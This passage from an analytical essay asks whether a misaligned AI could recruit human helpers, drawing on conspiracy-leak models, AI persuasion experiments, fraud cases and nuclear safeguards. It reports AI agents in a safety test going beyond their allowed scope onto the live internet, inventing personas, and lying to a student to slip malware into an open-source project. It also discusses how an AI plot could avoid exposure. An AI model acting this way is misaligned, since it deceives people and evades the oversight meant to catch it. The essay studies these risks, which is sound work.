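| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

At the higher rate, an AI that needs thousands of knowing allies would very likely be exposed, but neither rate is much of an obstacle to a group of five. The philosopher Ryan Ross makes the same point in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, using Grimes's formula. At the lowest rate, a conspiracy of 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. So the model supports the bottleneck argument only against large plans, and it supports Bostrom and Yudkowsky if one or two helpers are enough.

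A plotter who understands this will keep the group small. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), which models secret coalitions in Britain's health service, concludes that a coalition should recruit only the minimum it needs, because each further member adds risk without making success more likely. In the model, an amnesty for members who confess makes everyone more likely to talk. This hurts the largest coalitions first, but a large enough increase in the chance of confession can make even the smallest coalition too risky to be worthwhile. A government could offer the same kind of amnesty to people who had knowingly helped an AI.

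### Problems with Grimes's estimate

Most of the criticism concerns the leak rate. All three conspiracies came to light, so they provide little evidence about those that never did, and if many conspiracies stay hidden, the true rate is lower. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, also objects to Grimes's dates for Tuskegee. Grimes counted from 1947, when penicillin was available and the doctors withheld it, but they had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting 40 years instead of 25 would cut the rate for that case to about 2.6 in a million, below the figure that Grimes treats as generous.

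Other errors work in the opposite direction. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) points out that the 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the NSA's entire staff, "from director down to janitor". Robbins thinks the real number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If only 300 people knew, the leak rate was a hundred times higher. Grimes admits he overcounted and says he did so to favour the conspirators. Nobody knows which errors are larger, so the estimate could be much too high or much too low.

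Ross also questions the assumption of independence. Someone who has kept a secret for ten years is probably better at it than the average recruit, and a conspirator who can threaten the others makes all of them less likely to talk. An AI that watched its allies' messages might keep them quiet in the same way, though feeling threatened also gives people a reason to want a way out.

*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, by a reader of the journal (nmrqip, 2016), identified an error in Grimes's formula. Some of his curves showed the chance that a secret had already been exposed falling as conspirators died, but that chance cannot fall, because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the equations for groups that change in size. His main results assumed a group of constant size and did not change.

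The formula also behaves oddly for very large groups. It treats the chance of a leak in a year as the average number of leaks, so that average can never exceed one a year. By this formula, even a secret shared by everyone on Earth would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. In Grimes (2021), *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, the same leak rate measured in weeks gives 45 weeks for a conspiracy of 886,640 drug company employees, while the yearly version gives about three years. The difference is negligible for groups of a few thousand or fewer at the lowest leak rate.

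A leak doesn't always expose a conspiracy, and this is the most important objection for an AI's plan. Grimes assumes that one leak is enough. But Frederic Whitehurst, who revealed the FBI's bad forensics, had written hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them for years. Hagen gives similar examples from the other two cases. A technician at the telephone company AT&T said in 2006 that it was helping the NSA to collect data, and two NSA employees also raised concerns, but little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. Several people tried to draw attention to the Tuskegee study before a newspaper story ended it. All three conspiracies continued after the first report, as in the scenario where nobody stops the AI until the tenth report.

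### Helpers who have nothing to reveal

Grimes counts only people who know enough about the deception to expose it. For example, if all 100,000 Manhattan Project workers had known about the bomb, his formula would give a 63% chance of exposure within three years at the lowest rate. If only 1,000 had known (an invented figure), the chance would be about 1%. An AI could tell nobody, in which case the count would be zero, and so would the chance of a leak from someone who knew the secret.

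That result overstates the AI's chances, because people who don't know they are keeping a secret have no reason to keep quiet about their work, and some may find it odd enough to report.

Suppose 1,000 unwitting helpers each have a 0.1% chance of reporting something odd during the plan. The chance of at least one report is then 63%, but the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million. If the authorities need ten reports to see a pattern, they will almost certainly miss the plan. If each helper's chance of reporting is 1%, the chance of ten or more reports rises to 54%.

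Lain and colleagues found that only 6% of employees who fell for the email reported it immediately if the company had not told them it was a trick. Most reports came from employees who had not fallen for it. People who have already done what the AI asked may therefore pose less danger to it than people who refused, at least in the short term.

But people can expose a plan they were never part of. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that Snowden, Whitehurst and Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, were not conspirators. They worked for the organisations involved, discovered what others were doing and objected. An accountant who unknowingly pays an AI's bills is in a similar position. Unlike a knowing ally, she has not decided to help the AI.

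### Replacing the illustrations with measurements

Researchers would have to measure p separately for each kind of task. Because the race depends on the ratio of p to r, counting the people who comply is not enough. An experiment could also record how many of the others would have told someone, and how soon. Testing several stories on the same kind of people would show how much success varies from story to story, which determines whether approaching more people helps.

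Such experiments can't show how many people a plan requires, but investigators could learn something about how many reports it takes to get a response by counting the warnings that came before anyone acted in past frauds and leaks. A single company can connect reports more easily because they all go to one place. If an AI approached people in a dozen countries, they would complain to different employers, websites and police forces, each of which might see only one report.

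## What experiments show about AI persuasion

Researchers can't test whether an AI could talk someone into helping to cause a catastrophe because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, causing real harm in an experiment on people is indefensible. Instead, they measure harmless outcomes, such as whether a conversation changes someone's opinion of a government policy or gets them to sign a petition. AI is very good at this kind of persuasion, but it is less clear how much that implies about its ability to persuade someone to carry out a critical act.

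### AI against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people who were good at persuasion and, in most cases, could win a £1,000 prize for it. The four experiments, which are the ones Clark described, included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Earlier work, including an experiment with GPT-4 by Salvi and others, had suggested only that AI might match or beat ordinary online workers.

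In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the persuasive effect is roughly the difference between the groups' average final ratings. An effect of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that a tenth of them moved by a hundred.

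| Human persuaders | Number | Experience and preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Selected online workers | 87 | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at a major international competition; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
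| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | A further eight hours studying and practising against the AI | 9.7 |

The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, moved people by 13 or 14 points, more than any human group did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues. No individual online worker or debater beat the AI average, and the best of them, a coached debater, scored 9.9.

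On these results, AI has probably reached superhuman persuasion in short typed conversations between strangers, but it may not have done so elsewhere. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and they warn that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders the listener already knows and trusts. If only one official can perform a critical act, an AI writing to her as a stranger would have to compete with colleagues she has known for years.

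In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. Each person had first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity, or to an AI that discussed something else. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded more people to donate, and those who did also gave more.

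### Why the AI won

The AI kept its lead over debaters who had been coached, but lost it when the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed. In the first experiment, a debater's average message had 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second.

The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Groups that made more claims, whether human or AI, were more persuasive, and the number of claims accounted for about nine-tenths of the differences in persuasiveness between groups. The AI seems to have won by supplying more facts rather than by understanding its listeners better.

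Some of the AI's lead may come from the rules of the experiment. Human persuaders could not paste in text or type while they waited for a reply, so a campaign office with a stock of prepared answers might have done better than the debaters. But a misaligned AI would have no reason to slow down, and it would keep its advantage in any plan that depended on winning a typed argument. That advantage would matter less for a task like hiring someone to collect a parcel, which doesn't require presenting 37 facts.

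An earlier and larger study had already found that models persuade best with facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They gave the models various strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and supplying facts and evidence. Supplying facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to make moral appeals did worse than models given no particular strategy.

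The models became less accurate as they made more factual claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade people with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. But the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

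Listeners rarely noticed the errors in the 2026 experiments. People whose partner had made many false claims were hardly more likely than others to feel that the partner had lied. So an AI arguing about policy gains little by lying, but the person it is talking to is also unlikely to catch it. A plan like Yudkowsky's needs a different kind of lie, one about who wants a job done and why, and these experiments did not test whether people would believe that.

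Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation more directly, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro discussed public policy, finance or health with them while pursuing a hidden aim. In one version, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the aim and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read information cards slanted the same way.

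Gemini changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make it more successful, and the results varied by topic and country. Most of the other experiments described here studied people in Britain, so their figures may be a poor guide to how people elsewhere would respond.

### Larger models and personal information

In the 2025 study, a model trained with ten times as much computation was only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Each further gain of that size takes another tenfold increase, so making models more persuasive this way quickly becomes expensive. Larger models alone are therefore unlikely to make these figures out of date soon.

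How developers finished training a model mattered more. The versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025, which were probably about the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which of a dozen replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small open model that could run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A fairly small AI could therefore persuade people well, but it would need records of many earlier attempts.

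Another 2025 study led by Hackenburg is titled *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion*. Its finding seems less favourable to large models than the results for conversation, but both may be right. A conversation gives a model more chances to use its abilities, because the model has to answer objections as they come up. GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it wrote.

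The evidence on personalisation conflicts more seriously. In some conditions of the 2025 study, the models were given a participant's opinion on the issue and the reasons for it, and in others they were also given details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added only about 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Akbulut and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 study by Matz and others, in which messages an AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than general ones. They suggest that the two research groups may have meant different things by personalisation.

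In either case, the AI had far less information about its listener than an assistant has about someone whose letters it reads, so the small effect in the 2025 study is weak evidence against the worry about trusted advisers.

### Reaching voters

According to Akbulut and colleagues, a 2025 study by Lin and others found that AI could persuade voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, mostly by giving them relevant facts and evidence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes two survey experiments in which seven leading models changed political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. The models were much more effective when they argued for the Democratic position than for the Republican one.

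A campaign has to reach voters before it can persuade them, and people can ignore a chatbot more easily than an advertisement in the middle of a programme. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) considered both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They concluded that traditional campaigning was still much easier to scale, and that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracies. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

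This is consistent with the finding that AI is more persuasive than campaign advertisements, because an advertisement that moves each viewer very little can still win more votes than a chatbot that moves a few people a lot. But reaching people has probably become easier for AI since 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Hundreds of millions of people also start conversations with chatbots every week.

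Evidence that knowing a message comes from an AI puts some people off is weak so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This is evidence against the suggestion on LessWrong that people can easily resist an AI because they know they are talking to a machine.

### When the listener is another AI

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report by Shanghai AI Laboratory (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), reports much higher success rates. All the listeners in its experiments were language models, so the rates do not estimate how often an AI could persuade a person. In one experiment, ten models changed the listener's attitude in 82% to 99% of cases. In another, they changed the listener's vote in 65% to 94% of cases.

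In the first set of figures, any movement in the intended direction, however small, also counts as a success. And language models are unusually easy to persuade, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to training that rewards models for pleasing users. When the researchers trained two models to hold their positions, the average change in opinion fell by 62% in one and 49% in the other.

In an earlier edition of the report, people discussed nine controversial topics with language models. The more capable models were more persuasive, while weaker ones were more likely to strengthen the opinion they were arguing against. Among the newer models, general ability was a poor predictor of success at changing another model's vote, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest success rate of all ten models.

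The results on AI listeners are more relevant to Christiano's scenario, where AI systems do most of the policing of other AI systems. A misaligned AI there might have to persuade an AI supervisor that developers had trained to be agreeable. That supervisor could be easier to persuade than a human, although its developers could also train it to resist persuasion, which they can't do with people.

### From opinions to actions

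Unlike several of these studies, which measured what people said they thought, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people would act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI spent about seven minutes trying to get each person to sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty, facial recognition or tree protection. The researchers told the AI not to reveal its purpose. To sign, people had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation.

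The share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment, and 19.7 points higher in the second, than among people who had talked to an AI about something else. In the second experiment, facts were the least effective of the eight strategies at getting people to sign, although they were among the best at changing opinions. Asking people to plan exactly when and how they would act worked better, as did leading them from small commitments to larger ones. The most effective strategy was letting the AI choose freely among the others, which raised signing by 23.7 points.

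The strategies and models that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that experiments on opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. They compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship between opinion change and signatures. Still, their conclusion fits another result. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

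The AI was therefore mostly getting people to act on views they already held. Very few people would help if it openly asked for help with a catastrophe, but many would if it claimed to be setting up a server for a medical charity, because most people already approve of medical charities. The petition results are a reason to worry about unwitting helpers, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI could turn someone against their own values.

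### What it costs to be persuaded

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that participants in such experiments lose nothing if they are persuaded of something false. Someone rating a housing policy therefore has little reason to resist changing her rating from 40 to 60. She would probably be more careful if she could lose her job for being wrong.

The donation experiment answers the objection as worded, because people gave away money they could have kept. But Claude raised only an extra 21 pence from the average person, about a minute's pay at the study's rate of about £12 an hour. The money came from a bonus participants had just received, and it went to a famous charity. Nobody had to break a rule, keep a secret or risk anyone's safety.

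A better test would ask more of people and see whether the AI still had an effect. The first petition experiment did a little of this by giving people bonuses of between 50 pence and £4, some of which they could donate to the organisation behind the petition. Talking to the AI raised donations by 8 pence on average, and by only 12 pence among those with £2 or £4 to give. People could also raise money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Those who talked to the AI clicked 2.3 more times on average, but excluding the child poverty petition, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

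This suggests that people who will sign a petition for an AI may not go to much more trouble for it. But the test wasn't very fair, because the AI was trying to get signatures, not donations or clicks. Claude did much better in the later experiment, where it was trying to get the donation.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest if a plan needs an officer to disobey orders or an executive to betray her company, since both know what they are risking. A freelancer who doesn't know about the plan sees no such risk. He also expects to be paid, so he might agree more readily than someone asked to give money away.

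But the freelancer has to read the message first. Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and expected a conversation, while most people delete messages from strangers. Participants in the 2025 study seemed interested, since they could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee and stayed for seven on average. But they had already signed up for a survey, and an AI messaging strangers would first have to get their attention.

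### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked to AI systems, debaters and canvassers. Five to ten months after those conversations, 2,782 people rated the policies again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave people from the donation experiment another £1 and found no sign that the earlier conversation still affected how much they gave.

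More of the effect persisted in the 2025 study, where people still showed 36% to 42% of it a month after talking to GPT-4o. The two results may differ because the effects were measured at different points in the same decline, though the models and issues also differed. Some effect remained even after several months, which is some evidence that participants had not just told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

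Fading would matter a great deal to an AI that had to keep a politician suspicious of her adviser for a year, or thousands of officials obedient for ten, though not to one that only needed someone to carry out one laboratory step that afternoon. To maintain its influence for years, an AI would have to keep talking to people, as an assistant in daily use would. These experiments can't show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether people would become harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a subject for future work.

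### The people an average hides

An average effect can hide large differences between people. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The researchers estimated from the 2025 data that an AI using the most persuasive combination of model, training and strategy would move people by 15.9 points on average, but would move those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Some of this difference is because people who already agree have less room to move.

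None of these figures shows who would do something dangerous if an AI asked, and such people may be very rare. Suppose one person in 20,000 would do it, as in the example of the rented server. Even if the 6,923 people in the 2026 experiments were a random sample of the public, there would be about a 71% chance that they included no such person. If they did include one, that person's answers would barely affect the average.

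The sample was also drawn from people who take surveys online rather than at random, and it may have left out many of those most attached to a chatbot or most desperate for money. The average is therefore a better guide to plans that need a particular official's help than to plans that any one of millions of people could help with.

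## What deceived people have done outside the laboratory

Frauds, accidents and news reports provide evidence about riskier acts than signing a petition or giving away a bonus. Most of the deceivers were human, but in one recent case it was an AI that nobody had told to deceive anyone.

### An AI agent and a software project

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that one of its tests had gone wrong. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network, in 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

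Most of the 19 actions belonged to one agent's long effort to get malicious code into myNetwork, a free program on GitHub. The agent needed approval from a maintainer, someone who decides which changes to accept. It researched the maintainers, submitted the code under an invented name and wrote to them as other invented people. It also created "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, to vouch for the code. This appears to be the incident Christiano described in the lecture that Field reported.

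The maintainer refused, but a bystander had objected first. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story, identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas who was looking for projects to improve his CV. He noticed the hidden malware and posted a warning. The agent, which Demir assumed was a human hacker, replied that its code was harmless, and "Lena Brandt" agreed. Demir told Reuters their arguments made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by the warning, and the maintainer then rejected the code "for security reasons".

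The agent failed to persuade the one person whose approval it needed. A single refusal is weak evidence about how often such approaches would work, especially since nobody knows what the maintainer would have done without Demir's warning. AISI thought that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One suspicious user ran the malicious code in an isolated environment to see what it did. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes on his blog a diagram from AISI's technical report, which indicates that the agent briefly had access to that environment.

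The diagram also indicates that the agent had picked the wrong program, apparently because it mistakenly believed that myNetwork was related to the challenge. Even if the maintainer had accepted the code, the agent would have been no closer to its goal. The agent was persistent and lied fluently, but it was a much worse planner than the AI Bostrom imagines.

AISI had also created unusual conditions. It gave the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that the models' developers normally use to block hacking. It told the agents which networks they could attack but, as OpenAI points out, did not explicitly tell them how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond it. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" in these conditions. In Scientific American's *AI agents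 went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly says that an AI system hacks when you ask it to.

They are right that the hacking needs little explanation, but nobody had asked the agent to invent colleagues or to argue down a student who was telling the truth. Agents also sometimes went beyond the test even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, earlier documented cases of AI deception in tests by METR had involved automated graders, not people. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several companies suggests the problem is hard to fix, since those companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it.

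### Did the agent know that the people were real?

The agent may have thought that the maintainers were part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So an honest mistake about who was real probably doesn't explain all of its behaviour.

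Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's own analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the incident record, compared with 0–13% for three other models. These figures apply only once a model has reached that point, and an ordinary run might never reach it.

Other models behave in similar ways. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters off, in scenarios where other language models simulated the outside world. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios. In the ten scenarios with the most attacks, complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49 after the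 researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope.

In those scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got the same automatic reply, to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as consent. It also often suspected that it was in a simulation, and Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of the attacks.

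The effect of the extra sentence is reassuring about an AI that misjudges what its users will allow, but the sentence would probably do little to restrain an AI with a harmful goal of its own. Because no human maintainer took part, the test measured how often a model tries to deceive people, but not how often people would give in.

### XZ Utils and Arup

XZ Utils is a free data-compression tool that most versions of the Linux operating system include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years on it and got much further than AISI's agent did in about a day and a half on myNetwork.

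In 2021, Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils. In 2022, several other people, still unidentified, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand over some of the work. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the right to publish new versions. In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a hidden back door that could eventually have let its owner into an enormous number of computers.

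Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the back door by accident in late March because logging in to one of his test machines took about half a second longer than it should have. By then the bad version had reached test editions of several Linux systems, but hardly any computers in ordinary use.

This is the best real example of a few deceivers winning over one well-placed person. Collin helped them unwittingly, and it's hard to say what he should have done differently. He was an overworked volunteer who accepted help from someone who had done good work for a long time. Mercier's checks on a speaker's competence and interests would have given him little protection, because Jia Tan was competent and seemed to share his interests.

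An AI could keep up many such friendships at once and might easily spend two years on them. The failure at myNetwork is therefore poor evidence about an AI that took its time. XZ Utils is limited evidence too, because nobody knows what Jia Tan planned to do with the back door, and someone with access to many computers would still have to do more to cause mass death or the loss of human control.

The fraud at Arup, a British engineering company, was much quicker. In early 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected fraud, but was reassured by a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the financial officer and several colleagues. He made 15 transfers worth about 200 million Hong Kong dollars (roughly US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only when he later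 checked with head office.

The employee was suspicious but was still deceived, because he relied on evidence that the fraudsters had supplied to settle his doubts. An executive at Ferrari avoided this mistake in July 2024, when a caller imitated the voice of the company's chief executive. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

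Human criminals ran the Arup fraud and used AI only for the faces and voices. This matters little for judging how people respond, since the employee would have seen the same call if an AI had run the fraud. A more important limit is that making payments was part of his job, and he thought he was obeying his superiors in an unusual but legitimate matter. His case is good evidence that people will misuse their authority if they believe a false story, but not that he would have done something he knew to be dangerous.

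### People who acted on a chatbot's encouragement

Collin and the Arup employee thought they were dealing with people. Others have done costly things knowing that they were talking to a machine.

*The New York Times* reported in August 2025 on Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness. Over three weeks, he spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him. With its encouragement, he wrote to security agencies and computer scientists to warn them. He stopped believing in the theory after describing it to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false.

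Other cases were violent. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his chatbot girlfriend on the companion app Replika that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut. For months, ChatGPT had supported his suspicions that she and others were plotting against him.

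It is hard to know what the chatbots contributed. Soelberg had a long history of mental illness. Before he used Replika, Chail had applied for jobs that would have brought him close to the royal family. The chatbot probably made it easier for him to go on with his plan, but it didn't give him the idea. Brooks's case is better evidence that a chatbot can lead someone into a delusion, because he had no such plan or illness beforehand.

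But Brooks would have been a bad accomplice, because the first thing he did with his discovery was alert the authorities. An AI with a secret plan needs helpers who can be discreet and follow instructions, and people with delusions often can't do either.

Users' attachment to AI models has affected what companies do. In August 2025, users demanded that OpenAI bring back GPT-4o, and within days it did so for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. The protests kept GPT-4o available for another six months, though there is no sign that it organised them. A model that did act to stay in use might benefit from users like these, who could help it without keeping secrets or breaking rules.

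### How common is this?

The best figures come from AI companies, because only they can see the conversations. OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude.

| What they counted | How common |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | 0.07% |
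| ChatGPT users showing signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week | 0.15% |
| Claude conversations with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Claude conversations with severe potential to lead the user to act against their own values | about 1 in 6,000 |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two figures would correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. An AI whose plan needed one susceptible person would therefore have many candidates. But the figures can't show how many people a chatbot made ill. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so among hundreds of millions of users, many would show signs of psychosis whatever ChatGPT said to them. OpenAI also warned that conversations like these are rare and therefore hard to count.

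The figures for Claude describe what a conversation might lead to, which is usually all that a transcript can show. Sharma and colleagues did find some people who had acted, for example by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and then regretted it. They also found that users tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly than others, which gives a company that trains its models on users' ratings a reason to be careful.

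### Pursuing an outcome and agreeing with the user

ChatGPT and AISI's agent both told people false things, but the agent was working towards a particular result. When Demir objected, it argued with him, produced a second witness and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A chatbot that has learned to please people tends to support whatever the user already believes, and may support the opposite for the next user.

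A system that is only agreeing with someone should give way when the person resists, while one that is pursuing an outcome should try something else. Brooks's case is hard to classify by this test, because he kept expressing doubts and ChatGPT kept overcoming them. It may have been responding to what he obviously hoped was true, or continuing the story the two of them had built up over weeks. But nothing suggests that it had a goal of getting his letters to the security agencies.

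This difference is very important for a plan that needs people to do specific things, because agreement led one user to contact the security agencies and another to go to a castle. Half a million people with strange beliefs are no use to an AI that doesn't ask them for anything in particular. The danger would come from an AI that agreed with someone for months to win their trust and then made one request. None of these chatbot cases clearly fits that description.

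*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 LessWrong essay by Adele Lopez, describes chatbot personas whose users post texts online that are meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. This may be the closest real example of people working for an AI's benefit. It doesn't show that the personas have a plan, because chain letters also spread by getting people to copy them, and they have no plan.

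### Which cases come to light

These cases all came to light because something went wrong for the deceiver or because the result was too dramatic to hide. If Freund had not investigated a half-second delay, the XZ Utils attacker might still pass for a helpful volunteer. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked, and discovered its incident only because its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI then began searching about 40,000 earlier test runs for similar behaviour, according to The Record.

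Failed attempts are even easier to miss. Two weeks after Freund's discovery, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many widely used programs, announced that strangers had also urged it to give them control of a project, and that it had refused. Few people outside the foundation would have heard of this without the publicity about XZ Utils.

Even good records of fraud usually leave out failed attempts. In 2024, the FBI received 21,442 complaints about business email compromise, with losses of about $2.8 billion. In this type of fraud, the fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment. The complaints are ample evidence that employees can be deceived into sending money, but nobody knows how many others ignored similar messages.

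The XZ Utils case shows that a careful person can be won over, but not how many people an AI would have to approach, or how many of them would raise the alarm first. If fraudsters won over two maintainers and one was later found out, the newspapers would carry the same single story whether the fraudsters had approached ten maintainers or 10,000. The success rate would be 20% in the first case and 0.02% in the second. GitHub and the large email providers could come closer to an answer, because they can see some of the approaches that nobody reports.

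## How far one person's act can go, and what stands in its way

Lasse Collin's trust gave an attacker a possible way into a great many computers, but not the means to kill millions of people. Most people could not cause a catastrophe even if an AI dictated everything they did, because nothing they have access to is dangerous enough. One person would therefore be enough only if their act could do far more harm than Collin's and nobody else would stop it in time.

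Nuclear weapons, biology and political power are the obvious areas where one person's act could lead to catastrophe. A launch order could kill millions of people within an hour, a new disease could spread without further help, and a coup can put a country's army under the control of a few plotters. People have worried about all of these for decades, so each already has safeguards. Their designers mostly had traitors, accidents and criminals in mind, not an honest person misled by an AI.

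### Nuclear weapons

An American officer can't launch a nuclear missile alone. Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must carry out every step together, in missile bunkers, submarines and bombers alike, according to the website PolicyRisk. Coded locks, known as permissive action links, also prevent a detonation unless the crew receives the right codes from the national command. The United States introduced these locks in the 1960s because officials feared that field commanders might use the weapons without the president's permission.

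An AI that won over one missile officer would therefore gain nothing. If it had a 20% chance with each of two officers, multiplying those chances gives a 4% chance of winning over both, and the officers would still lack the codes. Each officer also works beside someone who could easily notice odd behaviour and report it.

These safeguards apply to everyone below the president. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, says that the president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's agreement and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. A military aide stays close to him with a case that reportedly contains prepared war plans. The president also carries a card with codes that the Pentagon uses to confirm his identity, not to judge whether he has a good reason for the order.

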